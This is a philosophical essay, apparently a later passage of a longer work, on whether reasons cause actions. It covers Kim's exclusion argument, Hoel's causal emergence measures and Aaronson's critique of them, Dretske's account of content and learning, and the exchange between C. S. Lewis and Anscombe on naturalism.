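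A functionalist could object that nobody in the scrambled world has beliefs about rain. If a state is as likely to make someone leave her umbrella as take it, perhaps it can't amount to believing that it is raining and wanting to stay dry. This is a reasonable way to use the word "belief", and it would make the match between beliefs and actions partly a matter of definition. But we would still have to explain why a body has any states that fit the definition.

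There are 40,320 ways to pair the eight starting states with the eight later ones. Only 576 of them, or one in 70, have the woman take her umbrella exactly when she believes it is raining. With ten realisers of each belief and ten of each action, the proportion would be one in 184,756. If we were told that a law producing such a match had been picked at random, we would suspect that it hadn't been.

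But the real laws of physics don't vary from one brain to another. The law in the table represents what those laws do to a body built like hers, and their effect on a body with different wiring would be different. Pierre-Normand makes a similar comparison with an embryo, where chemistry explains each step of growth and biology explains why the steps produce a heart rather than a tumour. Since the same chemistry governs a tumour, the difference must lie in how the cells are organised. To explain why reasons and actions match, we therefore have to explain how people come to be built as they are, and learning and natural selection are the obvious candidates.

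The original law is remarkable because the grouping of states that works is the one we already use to make sense of people. Some grouping works in the scrambled world too. There, the odd-numbered states all lead to taking the umbrella and the even-numbered ones to leaving it, so "she was in an odd state" predicts her action perfectly. Butterfield points out that we can often make the levels mesh by redefining the classes, though he admits that this is determinism "by *fiat*", and that classes chosen to fit one step may fail at the next.

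This also shows that multiple realisation isn't enough to give reasons laws of their own, since the belief has four realisers under both laws but is a reliable guide to action only under the original one. Jerry Fodor argued in 1974 that sciences such as economics are independent of physics because the things they study, such as money, have such varied physical forms. David Papineau objected that Fodor simply assumed the levels would mesh, and Butterfield agrees.

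*Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) goes too far in the same direction as Fodor. It calls multiple realisation "the signature of a well-chosen projection", meaning a description that leaves out only physical differences that don't matter. The difference between states 1 and 2 doesn't affect whether the woman takes her umbrella in the original world, but it determines whether she takes it in the scrambled world, even though both states still realise her belief there.

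Real people don't meet the condition perfectly, since they sometimes forget their umbrellas. This needn't be a problem, because several equations of physics, including the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, describe large-scale behaviour that is consistent with the motion of particles only for a limited time, or for all but a small class of starting states. The micro-states don't have to be deterministic either. Atoms jostle a grain of pollen in water at random, but the probability of finding it in each place changes in a perfectly regular way. Reasons could likewise be fairly reliable guides to action even if physics fixed only the chances of what each neuron does.

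### Does physics leave anything out?

There is a strong objection to the argument that physics can't explain why the woman acts reasonably. Suppose she starts in state 1, the law takes state 1 to *c*, state 1 realises her belief and desire, and *c* realises taking the umbrella. It follows logically that she does what she has reason to do. The micro-state, the law and the facts about realisation therefore leave nothing for the reason to explain.

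One reply is that this derivation covers only one case. *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), an earlier paper by Butterfield, distinguishes explaining one instance of a pattern from explaining why we can expect the pattern in general. The distinction matters here because both laws take state 1 to *c*. The derivation from state 1 is therefore the same in the scrambled world, where the woman's belief has no bearing on what she does, so it can't show which of the two worlds the woman lives in.

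That seems a good answer to anyone who thinks tracing one physical path tells us everything, but the objector can also trace the other three. The original law takes the woman from 1 to *c*, from 2 to *a*, from 3 to *d* and from 4 to *b*, and all four end states are ways of taking the umbrella. The whole pattern now follows, and the derivation no longer works in the scrambled world.

Such a long list of alternatives seems able to explain a law, since it shows why the pattern holds. An opponent of reduction might disagree, but Sober asked whether we are really prepared to call a law inexplicable just because its derivation is "peppered with the word 'or'", and Butterfield answers "of course not!" So physics and the facts about realisation together entail both what the woman does and that she would have done the same in any of the states that realise her reason.

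The list is still less useful than the reason in one respect, because it doesn't show what the four paths have in common. It contains states 1 to 4 because in those states she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry. Nothing in the law picks them out, and a list of states 1, 3, 5 and 7 would be just as good physics.

*Distributional Counterfactual Dependence in the Special Sciences* (2026) suggests treating Kim's challenge as a problem of "replacement without loss", the problem of when a lower-level account preserves the explanation it is supposed to replace. A description of state 1 alone doesn't preserve the explanation by reasons, because it loses the pattern. The full list of states keeps the pattern, but we need the reason to decide which states belong on the list.

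If the four states share a pattern of average firing, that pattern could replace the reason with little or no loss. A replacement that also covered creatures with different brains would be harder to find, because those brains may share no pattern of firing, just as the two chess computers may share no pattern of currents. But one could still exist, and if there is a physical description of what the creatures share, an explanation that uses it will be a physical explanation.

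None of this shows that physics is incomplete. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) says that multiple realisation makes higher-level theories autonomous, in the sense of "never having to care" about the details below, but does not prevent us from reducing them to lower-level theories. These claims are compatible. We can know that the woman will take her umbrella without knowing which of four states she is in, and physics still determines that she will.

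Butterfield adds that a definition in physical terms might run to a million pages, which would make it useless to scientists. He mentions the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by a few simple rules and shapes called "gliders" travel across it. Everything that gliders do follows from the rules, but he thinks it would be mad to investigate them by working through the rules cell by cell, which is difficult because of our own limits.

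The same goes for the scientists in Dennett's fable. With enough computing power, they could have run every possible string through the second box and listed all the red ones without learning any English. If someone then told them that those strings were true sentences, they would understand the boxes much better but wouldn't have to correct any of their predictions.

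## Can the explanatory gain be measured?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure how much an explanation can improve our understanding without changing any prediction. He argues that a coarse description of a system can capture stronger causal relationships than a complete description of its parts. If that is true of brains, an explanation by reasons might be measurably better than one by micro-states.

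### Information in bits

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely states takes three such answers, so it is worth 3 bits. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a measure called *effective information*. We imagine setting a system to each of its states with equal probability, and calculate how much the state we set tells us about the next one:

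EI = H(next state) − H(next state | state we set)

H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. The first term is our uncertainty about the next state before we know which state we set, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains once we do know. As in a randomised trial, we set the states ourselves so that the result doesn't depend on how often each one happens to occur.

In the eight-state world, all eight outcomes are equally likely beforehand, and knowing the starting state removes all the uncertainty. The effective information is therefore 3 bits, the most that eight states allow. The scrambled law also gives each starting state its own outcome, so its effective information is 3 bits too. The two laws get different values only when we measure effective information for reasons and actions.

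| What we learn, and about what | Original law | Scrambled law |
|---|---|---|
| The exact state, about the exact outcome | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| The reason, about the exact outcome | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The reason, about the action | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The exact state, about the action, if we already know the reason | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Whether the woman takes her umbrella is a single bit of information, and her micro-state determines it under either law. Under the original law, someone who knows her reason already has the whole bit and learns nothing more about the action from her micro-state. Under the scrambled law, her reason gives no information about whether she takes the umbrella.

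Conversely, if we already know her exact state, her reason adds 0 bits under both laws. So in the original world, once we know either one, we don't need the other to predict her action. Hoel therefore needs something more to show that the coarse description is better.

### When grouping raises the score

Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed in 2013 that grouping states can sometimes raise effective information, and called this *causal emergence*. In Hoel's simplest example, a system in any of its first seven states moves at random to one of those seven, while the eighth state always stays as it is. If we set the eight states equally often, all eight outcomes are equally likely, which makes 3 bits of uncertainty. Learning that we set state 8 removes all of it. Learning that we set one of the others still leaves seven possibilities, or about 2.81 bits. Therefore

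EI = 3 − (7/8 × 2.81) ≈ 0.54 bits.

If we now treat the first seven states as one, the system has two states, each of which always leads to itself. Putting the system in each state half the time gives a score of 1 bit. Grouping nearly doubles the score because the differences it ignores have no effect on what happens next.

The gain doesn't depend on randomness. Suppose the first seven states all lead to state 1. The fine description again scores 0.54 bits, this time because the outcome is usually state 1, which leaves little uncertainty to remove. Hoel gives a larger example with six AND gates, each of which switches on only if both its inputs were on. Their behaviour is deterministic, but many states lead to the same next state. The system scores 2.43 bits when the gates are described individually and 3 bits when they are suitably grouped.

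Without noise or merging, grouping states can't raise the score. Each state then has its own guaranteed successor, so a description with *n* states scores log₂ *n* bits, and one with fewer states scores less. In the original umbrella world, grouping by reason lowers the score from 3 bits to 1. If the laws of physics are deterministic and never merge states, grouping the complete micro-states of a real woman and her surroundings can't raise the score either.

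### The 2025 revision

Effective information favours descriptions with many states. A light switch that works perfectly scores 1 bit, while an equally reliable dial with 256 settings scores 8. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, takes the number of states out of the comparison by dividing by it:

determinism = 1 − H(next state | state we set) / log₂ *n*

specificity = H(next state) / log₂ *n*

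score = determinism + specificity − 1

Determinism is 1 if every state has a guaranteed outcome and 0 if outcomes are completely random. Specificity is 1 if every outcome is equally likely overall and 0 if all states lead to the same outcome. The score is effective information divided by log₂ *n*, so it runs from 0 to 1 and is no longer in bits.

| System | Determinism | Specificity | Score | Score after grouping |
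|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states shuffle at random | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Seven states merge into one | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Umbrella world, original law | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Umbrella world, scrambled law | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Grouping by reason no longer causes a loss under the original law, but it still produces no gain. Hoel (2026) acknowledges in *Quantifying emergent complexity* that the gain vanishes whenever the fine level has neither noise nor merging.

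Hoel derives determinism and specificity from two simpler ideas. A cause's *sufficiency* is the probability of the effect given the cause, and its *necessity* is 1 minus the probability of the effect without it. These are graded versions of List and Menzies's presence and absence conditions. State 1 has a sufficiency of 1 for taking the umbrella, but three of the other seven states also lead to taking it, so its necessity is only 4/7. The reason scores 1 on both. The reason gains here even though the law merges no states, because asking why she took the umbrella, rather than why she ended up in *c*, counts four outcomes as one.

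The revision also changes Hoel's answer to Kim. The first version selected the one scale with the highest score, so a coarse cause could exclude the fine one. The second measures what each scale adds to the finer scales below it, and the fine scale keeps its own share. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends this from a single sequence of groupings to every possible grouping. A system with just eight states has 4,140 of them.

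### Where the noise comes from

No study of a brain includes everything that could affect it. Suppose influences from outside the woman's brain disturb it, so that each of states 1 to 4 leads to any of *a* to *d* with equal probability, and each of 5 to 8 to any of *e* to *h*. Knowing her exact state then gives us only 1 bit of information about the exact outcome, the same amount that knowing her reason gives us about her action. On the first version of the theory, grouping her states by reason produces no gain here. On the revised version, it raises the score from 0.33 to 1. Hoel uses a similar system to show that the first version missed cases.

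But we could extend the description to cover the surroundings. Say they have four possible states, and these determine which of the four outcomes occurs. Brain and surroundings together have 32 states. If each leads to a different next state, the fine description scores 1 again and the gain disappears, although nothing in her brain has changed.

This makes it doubtful that the gain is a fact about her brain alone. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, argues that the large scale has no greater causal power, since "nothing has changed other than our way of describing the system". He still thinks the theory objectively measures which descriptions pick out reliable patterns. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, similarly treat emergence as relative to a chosen grouping and a chosen property, but they do not think grouping automatically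 produces it. When they reduced two networks of 450 nodes to 9 communities each, all three of their measures of cohesion rose in one network and fell in the other.

That division seems right. It is a fact about the woman's brain that states 1 to 4 reliably lead to taking the umbrella despite the jostling, and no choice of description could make the scrambled brain do the same. But whether this counts as an improvement on the fine description depends on how much of her surroundings the fine description includes.

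Hoel replies that some of the noise may be real, since physics may be indeterministic, and chaotic systems can amplify small chance events. If so, part of the gain might remain in even the most complete description, though the reason still wouldn't select among the outcomes that physics leaves open. He also says that a model of the whole universe would leave no one outside it to intervene, and so would contain no causes. This is close to Russell's view of fundamental physics. If this is right, causes appear only in descriptions that leave something out, which supports the idea that the gain depends on the description.

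In practice, nobody can calculate the score for a brain's micro-states. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that calculating effective information requires knowing both the fine-scale dynamics and the right grouping, which researchers rarely do. They have found gains in brain scans, but a scan is already a very coarse description of the brain.

### Is the comparison fair?

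The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017) that Hoel changes the odds between the two measurements. He thinks the theory's central result comes from this change, which he calls a normalization issue. When we set the eight states equally often, the group of seven comes up seven-eighths of the time, but when we set the two groups equally often, it comes up half the time. The gain disappears if we use the same odds for both measurements. If we keep the odds at seven to one, the grouped description also scores 0.54 bits. If we instead set state 8 half the time and share the other half among the remaining seven, the exact states also score 1 bit.

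Knowing an exact state is always at least as informative as knowing the group it belongs to, because anyone who knows the state can work out the group. The objection does not affect the 1 bit for the woman's reason, because each of her two states of mind has four realisers, so the odds are even on both descriptions.

Hoel answers in *A primer on causal emergence* that Aaronson's rule would make ordinary experiments absurd. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, we would have to weight "up" and "down" by the number of atomic arrangements that realise each. Nobody tests switches or medicines that way, and *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still gives each large-scale state an equal probability. Hoel is right about how to test a switch, but Aaronson's objection concerns the comparison between two scales. If the experimenter changed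 the probabilities between the two measurements, a difference in scores doesn't show that the coarse description contains extra information.

The revised theory recommends equal odds at each scale but can now find a gain without them. In the example of the seven shuffling states, matched odds give both descriptions 0.54 bits. The fine description's score is 0.54 divided by 3, or 0.18, and the grouped description's is 0.54 divided by 1, so the gain is 0.36. This answers the charge that mismatched odds create the whole effect. It doesn't answer Aaronson's general point, because both descriptions carry the same information and only the divisor differs. The grouped description is more efficient because it needs fewer distinctions to carry that information. Such efficiency is a virtue in an explanation, much the same one that Yablo's proportionality was meant to capture, but it doesn't give the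 grouped description additional causal power.

Hoel concedes in his reply to Aaronson that a better question is why anyone should trust effective information in particular. *Consilience in Causation* (2025), which he co-wrote, addresses this by applying more than a dozen measures of causation to a simple model, and finds cases of emergence with all of them. The earlier version, *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022), mentions one exception, in which overall effective information showed no gain when the states had their observed frequencies, as we would expect from Aaronson's argument.

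### Interventions with no definite effect

Eberhardt and Lee (2022) raise a different problem in *Causal Emergence*. Hoel defines setting a group as the average of setting each of its members, which hides any differences in how the members behave. In the scrambled world, "make her believe that it is raining" has no definite effect on the umbrella, because the effect depends on which realiser the experimenter happens to produce. Hoel's rule implies that she takes the umbrella half the time, but only because the rule gives the four realisers equal weight. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out that setting a patient's total cholesterol is ambiguous in the same way.

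Eberhardt and Lee also show that grouping states and running the system forward can give different answers depending on which we do first. Suppose state 1 leads to 2, state 2 leads to 3, and state 3 stays put, and we group 1 with 2. After one step, half of the systems that started in the group are still in it. If we apply that rule twice, we predict that a quarter will still be there after two steps, but none will.

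The revised theory deals with both problems by excluding the groupings that cause them. Hoel starts the system in every possible state, follows it for five steps at both scales, and rejects a grouping if the two scales ever give different results. This test is a version of Butterfield's meshing condition that allows for chance. It rules out grouping 1 with 2, and would rule out grouping by reason in the scrambled world. However, Jansma and Hoel drop the test in their extension of the theory, reporting that it made no significant difference to their results. That may be true for the systems they studied, but without the test, the theory again allows the ambiguous groupings.

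Eberhardt and Lee's remaining objection is that the equal odds come from the experimenter rather than the system. The revision only partly resolves this. Whether there is a gain no longer depends on equal odds, but the size of the gain still does.

All these scores depend only on how likely each state is to lead to each of the others. The label "low" therefore gets the same scores as the woman's reason, and in the scrambled world "odd" gets a perfect score. In the jostled world, a search through all possible groupings would put states 1 to 4 together without any information about rain.

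## Can what a reason says affect where the body goes?

The woman's belief, unlike a label such as "low", is about something. It is about rain, which is why it gives her a reason to take an umbrella. Philosophers call what a person believes the *content* of the belief. But the neurons that realise her belief affect other neurons through their electrical and chemical properties, and it isn't obvious that the belief's content makes any difference.

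In 1988, Fred Dretske illustrated this problem with a soprano, much like Block's singer, whose high notes shatter glass whatever her words mean. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* explains that he thought a theory of reasons had to show that meaning as such helps to explain behaviour, and does so as a cause.

This problem would remain even if the exclusion argument failed. If the belief is just a pattern of neural firing, there is no second cause to exclude, but the pattern's content might still have nothing to do with why her hand moves. The exclusion argument also threatens the causal role of properties that have no content, such as a bicycle's rigidity.

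### A coin, a slug and a brain in a vat

The problem gets worse if a belief's content depends on things outside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a belief with a quarter in a vending machine. The coin is a quarter partly because it came from a United States mint, but the machine responds only to features such as size and weight, so a good enough fake coin would work equally well.

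Externalists hold that the content of a belief similarly depends on a person's surroundings and history. On their view, the woman's thoughts are about rain because she or people she has learned from have encountered rain. If an exact duplicate of her brain had always floated in a vat, where a computer fed it the same signals that her brain receives from her body, externalists would say that the duplicate had no beliefs about rain. Yet whenever her brain sent the signal that closes her fingers, the duplicate would send the same signal down a wire.

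This is compatible with supervenience, because rain and computers are physical too. But the belief now supervenes on much more than her brain, perhaps including her past, which weakens one defence against exclusion. By Bennett's test, the belief and its physical basis didn't overdetermine the movement, because the basis couldn't have the same effect without the belief. The duplicate's brain state, however, does have the same effect without the belief. We could restore the defence by counting her surroundings and past as part of the physical basis, but most of that basis would then have played no direct part in closing her fingers this morning.

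One response is to look for *narrow content*, content that the two brains share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to saying that the quarter and the slug share a "narrow value", which seems like a category invented to avoid the difficulty. Some philosophers are more optimistic, but narrow content would at best be less than the belief that it is raining.

Another response is to describe the effect more broadly. If Lilian reaches for a glass because she believes it contains water, her reaching is an attempt to get *water* only because a belief about water caused it. Likewise, the duplicate brain can't try to take an umbrella. That is true, but it may only reflect how we describe actions. It doesn't show that the belief's being about water helped cause the reaching.

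### Steps that follow form

A calculator shows how purely physical steps can give the right answers. One of its basic circuits adds two binary digits. It has two input wires and two output wires, called "carry" and "sum". The sum wire has a high voltage when exactly one input does, and the carry wire has a high voltage when both inputs do.

| Inputs | Outputs (carry, sum) | If high means 1 and low means 0 | If high means 0 and low means 1 |
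|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low, low | 0 + 0 = 00 | 1 + 1 = 11 |
| Low, high | Low, high | 0 + 1 = 01 | 1 + 0 = 10 |
| High, high | High, low | 1 + 1 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 01 |

In binary, 10 is two and 11 is three. So every sum is right if high voltage means 1 and wrong if it means 0. The voltages are the same either way, and an engineer can predict them without knowing what they stand for. But the circuit's designer chose this arrangement because its answers are true when high voltage means 1.

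Logic also has rules that anyone can follow by attending only to the form of sentences. From "if A, then B" and "A", we may write down "B", and if the first two sentences are true, the third is too. Perhaps the woman's brain works similarly when she concludes "I'll need my umbrella" from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, I'll need my umbrella". Her neurons would then respond only to one another's firing, and she would still reason correctly.

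This removes any conflict between physical causation and good reasoning, but it leaves content in much the same position as the meaning of the soprano's words. It also doesn't explain why a brain that nobody designed would have steps that fit the meanings of its states.

In 1988, Jackson and Pettit gave content a more modest role. They argued that it programs for a movement, which means that it doesn't produce the movement but ensures the presence of something that does. A property that depends on history can do this. For example, being a genuine quarter ensures that a coin has a size and weight that a vending machine accepts, although the machine can't detect where the coin was minted. The duplicate brain is no objection, since genuine quarters work the machine reliably even if a slug works it too. But quarters are reliable because mints make them to a standard and manufacturers build machines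 to match. Beliefs need something that similarly ties their content to the physical states that move the body.

### What triggers a movement and what set it up

Dretske begins his answer by distinguishing two kinds of cause, which *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* illustrates with a computer cursor. Moving the mouse is the *triggering* cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are its *structuring* causes, because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect. Dretske thinks that biological events trigger what we do, and that facts about what our internal states represent can be structuring causes.

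He also has an unusual view of behaviour. The woman's taking her umbrella is the whole process in which an internal state causes her hand to move, not just the movement itself. Explaining her behaviour therefore means explaining why that state causes that movement.

Suppose that when she was a girl, two groups of neurons could have come to control her reaching for an umbrella. Group R fired when it was raining, and group B fired when the neighbour's dog barked. She took an umbrella on a hundred mornings, half of them wet. The dog barked on half the wet mornings and half the dry ones. Each time a group fired, its connection to the reaching movement gained a point if the umbrella kept her dry and lost a point if she didn't need it.

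| Group of neurons | Wet mornings | Dry mornings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, firing when it rained | +50 | 0 | +50 |
| B, firing when the dog barked | +25 | −25 | 0 |
| R, if it had fired only on dry mornings | 0 | −50 | −50 |

R, rather than B, therefore came to trigger the movement. If someone had crossed the connections from her eyes and ears at birth, so that R fired only on dry mornings, R would never have come to trigger it. What R indicated (what it reliably went with) affected how her brain developed.

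This morning, R makes her hand move by its electrical effects alone. But it has those effects on her hand because it used to fire when it was raining. The account also explains mistakes. If R fires because a sprinkler is hitting the window, she still takes her umbrella, and she does so because R was a sign of rain when she was learning.

This kind of learning could explain how someone in the scrambled world might come to live as people do in the original one. The laws of physics would stay the same, but her brain would change until the states in which she believed it was raining usually led her to take an umbrella.

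### Does the content come too late?

One objection is that learning is a local process. R's connection grew stronger because some signal of comfort reached it while it was active, and a computer could send the same signals to the brain in the vat. *It Is What You Think* connects such worries with the idea that nothing acts at a distance and that causal powers must therefore depend on what is nearby. But distant causes can work through local ones. Sunlight has to reach your skin to burn it, but the sun is still a cause of the burn. In the woman's case, the rain made R fire and also made the umbrella useful.

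A more awkward point is that R indicated rain before it had any function. For Dretske, R came to *represent* rain, and so could misrepresent a sprinkler as rain, by being recruited for what it indicated. So it seems that R was wired as it was because of its earlier correlation with rain, and not because of the content it acquired in the process. Dretske has explained that the content and the wiring match because they have a common history, but he has not shown that the content produced the wiring.

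Critics also object that Dretske's account makes a belief's content matter only to what happened during learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this odd, since we normally think our beliefs matter to what we are doing now. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes a similar and widespread criticism, that Dretske explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, when we wanted to know how content contributes to each particular movement. The paper suggests extending Dretske's nonreductive account of behaviour to the mental states themselves.

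We can test the complaint by imagining that a surgeon gave another woman exactly the same wiring last night. Her R neurons have no history with rain, so on Dretske's view they don't represent it. Her hand will still move this morning just as the first woman's does. So the critics are right that once the wiring is in place, the content isn't needed to make the hand move.

But it is slightly misleading to say that past content works and present content is idle. On Dretske's view, R's history determines what R represents this morning and also explains why R leads to taking an umbrella rather than leaving it. Similarly, we can explain why a key opens a door today by saying that a locksmith cut it to fit, even if that was years ago. Such an explanation answers the kind-of-path question, but not the exact-path question of whether the woman's hand ends up in *c* or *a*.

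Dretske's account has more trouble with new thoughts. If the woman hears that her office has banned umbrellas, she will probably take a raincoat, even though no history of reward links that exact thought to that movement. To explain this, the account also needs something like the calculator's steps, which can apply to new inputs because they depend on form. Learning would then explain how she acquired concepts and habits of inference, and the steps would explain how she combines them in new cases.

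Natural selection could have the same effect as learning, over many generations. Ancestors whose brains took them from a sign of danger to a suitable response would have left more descendants, whether or not any of them learned the response. But selection favours useful responses, which needn't involve true beliefs. Suppose one rustle in twenty is a snake, and an animal loses one unit of energy by running away and the equivalent of a hundred by being bitten. Over twenty rustles, an animal that always runs loses 20 units and one that never runs loses 100. Selection would favour running, even if the animal ran because it thought "snake" and was wrong nineteen times out of twenty. True beliefs are often useful, especially to creatures that combine them in many different ways, but selection doesn't guarantee them.

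### The black dog

This raises a doubt about the whole argument. If physical causes fully explain our beliefs, perhaps we have no reason to trust any of them, including the belief that physical causes fully explain our beliefs. C. S. Lewis (1947), in *Miracles*, made this case against "naturalism", the view that nature is a single interlocking system and that nothing exists outside it. (He was a literary scholar and novelist, and not the David Lewis who wrote about causation.)

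C. S. Lewis compares two explanations of why a man thinks a dog is dangerous. In one, the man has often seen it muzzled and has noticed messengers avoiding the house. In the other, the dog is black, and a black dog bit him when he was a child. The second explanation discredits the man's belief. Lewis proposes as a general rule that a thought is worthless if irrational causes fully explain it. He argues that naturalism implies all thoughts have such causes, so a naturalist's best reasoning has no more value than the ideas of a man with a bit of bone pressing on his brain. He rejects an appeal to natural selection as circular, because we know about selection only by inference, and "useful, therefore true" would be another inference.

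The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe replied to C. S. Lewis at Oxford's Socratic Club in February 1948. Her paper, which appears in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, distinguishes irrational causes, such as prejudice and wishful thinking, from non-rational ones, such as a brain tumour. A tumour is non-rational even if we know from experience that tumours go with irrational beliefs. We dismiss a man's report of rats during delirium tremens because we know that people in that condition see things that aren't there, not because his report has a cause.

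Anscombe also argued that a causal account of a thought does not settle whether the reasoning is good. We can judge whether a written argument's conclusion follows without knowing how someone came to write it. A physiologist who explained the writer's hand movements would be answering a different question, so even a complete physiological explanation would leave room for one that gives the writer's reasons. Anscombe concluded that if a man has good reasons for a belief and they are genuinely his, his belief is rational whatever its causes.

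Anscombe was right that reasoning can be valid even when it has non-rational causes. A proof doesn't become invalid because neurons helped to write it, and a calculator's circuit adds correctly although its voltages are non-rational. But it also matters whether a person's reasons are "genuinely his". A juror may hear excellent evidence of guilt and be able to repeat it, yet believe the defendant is guilty only out of prejudice. Anscombe granted that we can ask what in fact led someone to an opinion, and that this question is in some sense causal. But she thought that a person's rationality depends on the answer to a different question, "What are your reasons?" The juror could answer that question excellently, so her account still faces Davidson's challenge.

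### What grounds have to do with believing

C. S. Lewis accepted that he had misused "irrational" and "valid". *What Lewis Really Did to Miracles* (Smilde, 2011) reports that he rewrote the chapter in 1959, replacing its last ten paragraphs with twenty-five new ones. The new version, *The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism*, separates two senses of "because". "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday" gives a cause. "Grandfather must be ill today because he hasn't got up yet" gives a ground, since staying in bed is evidence of his illness but didn't make him ill.

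C. S. Lewis asks what the grounds for a belief have to do with the belief actually occurring, since every step in good reasoning needs a ground and every event in nature needs a cause. One thought can't cause another just by being a ground for it, or we would draw every conclusion that follows from anything we think. He answers that a thought can cause another by being *seen* to be a ground for it. But he thinks naturalism leaves no room for such insight, because real knowledge has to be determined solely by the thing known. Similarly, he says, the ringing in one's ears isn't real hearing if a cold fully explains it.

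The Leadership University lecture *Lewis on Naturalism* presents Lewis's revised argument, which includes the premise that our inferences aren't generally reasonable if the presence or absence of rational grounds has no causal influence on them. The argument also depends on naturalism ruling out such an influence. According to an Internet Infidels article, Lewis thought naturalism does this because, on the naturalist's account, the same causal process would lead to the same conclusion if the grounds were taken away.

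His own example suggests otherwise. If the first man learns that the muzzle was on a different dog and that messengers avoid the house because of its steep steps, he will probably stop thinking the dog is dangerous. The man with the childhood fear will probably stay afraid whatever he learns. Both beliefs have entirely physical causes, but only the first depends on the evidence.

This may show only that the man's *beliefs about* the evidence matter. The logical connection between premises and conclusion is not an event, so we can't remove it to see what happens, but we can give him other arguments. If he accepts valid ones and rejects invalid ones over a wide range of subjects, because of how learning and selection have shaped his brain, then an argument's validity helps to explain why he accepts it, just as "one and one make two" helps to explain why the circuit gives 10. This kind of explanation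 needs no gap in the physical causes.

The comparison with hearing also counts against C. S. Lewis's view. When someone hears a bell, every step from the bell to the brain has a physical explanation. It counts as hearing because the bell is one of the causes, and a complete physical explanation would include the bell rather than replace it. Mathematical knowledge is harder to explain because numbers don't act on our senses. A naturalist has to explain it through the structure of our reasoning and how we came to reason that way.

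His point about selection and experience is better. Someone who has often found fire where there was smoke will come to expect fire, but this isn't yet an inference, and neither is expecting every swan to be white. The girl's R neurons could give her only an expectation. People can also ask *why* smoke and fire go together and revise what they expect. Form-driven mechanisms show that a physical system could do some of this, but they don't explain how human beings came to recognise a reason as a reason. Anscombe thought his revised chapter a real improvement, and Smilde quotes her 1981 verdict that there was still no answer to his question about the connection between grounds and the occurrence of a belief. That is a good reason for more work in psychology and philosophy, but it doesn't show that naturalism is false.

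### Can anyone assert that reasons do nothing?

Malcolm (1968), in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, raised a similar difficulty without arguing for anything supernatural. By "mechanism" he meant the view that a neurophysiological theory could explain and predict every movement of the human body except those caused by outside forces. He argued first that such a theory would leave no room for explanations by desires and intentions, because if the state of a man's nervous system is sufficient for his movements, they would have happened whatever he intended.

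Malcolm then applied this to the mechanist. Asserting something is an intentional act, so if mechanism rules out intentional acts, nobody can truly assert that mechanism is true. Nor can anyone accept it for good reasons. He didn't conclude that mechanism is self-contradictory, since there could be a world in which it was true and nobody asserted anything. Similarly, "Nobody is speaking" is false whenever someone says it aloud, but it is often true.

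The second step is persuasive if we accept the first. But the first assumes that if a physical state is sufficient for a movement, the intention can't have been necessary. The toy world is a counterexample, since state 1 is sufficient for taking the umbrella, but without her reason the woman would have left it behind. A mechanist can therefore say that she acted intentionally, and that mechanists also act intentionally when they assert their view.

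Malcolm's argument is a stronger objection to someone who accepts mechanism and also thinks that reasons have no bearing on what anyone does or believes. Suppose Kim's argument had persuaded a reader that reasons have no such bearing. If that conclusion were true, the argument's merits would have had no bearing on why the reader came to believe it. This wouldn't make any of the premises false, and the conclusion might still follow from them. But the reader could no longer say "I believe this because of the argument" in the ordinary sense.
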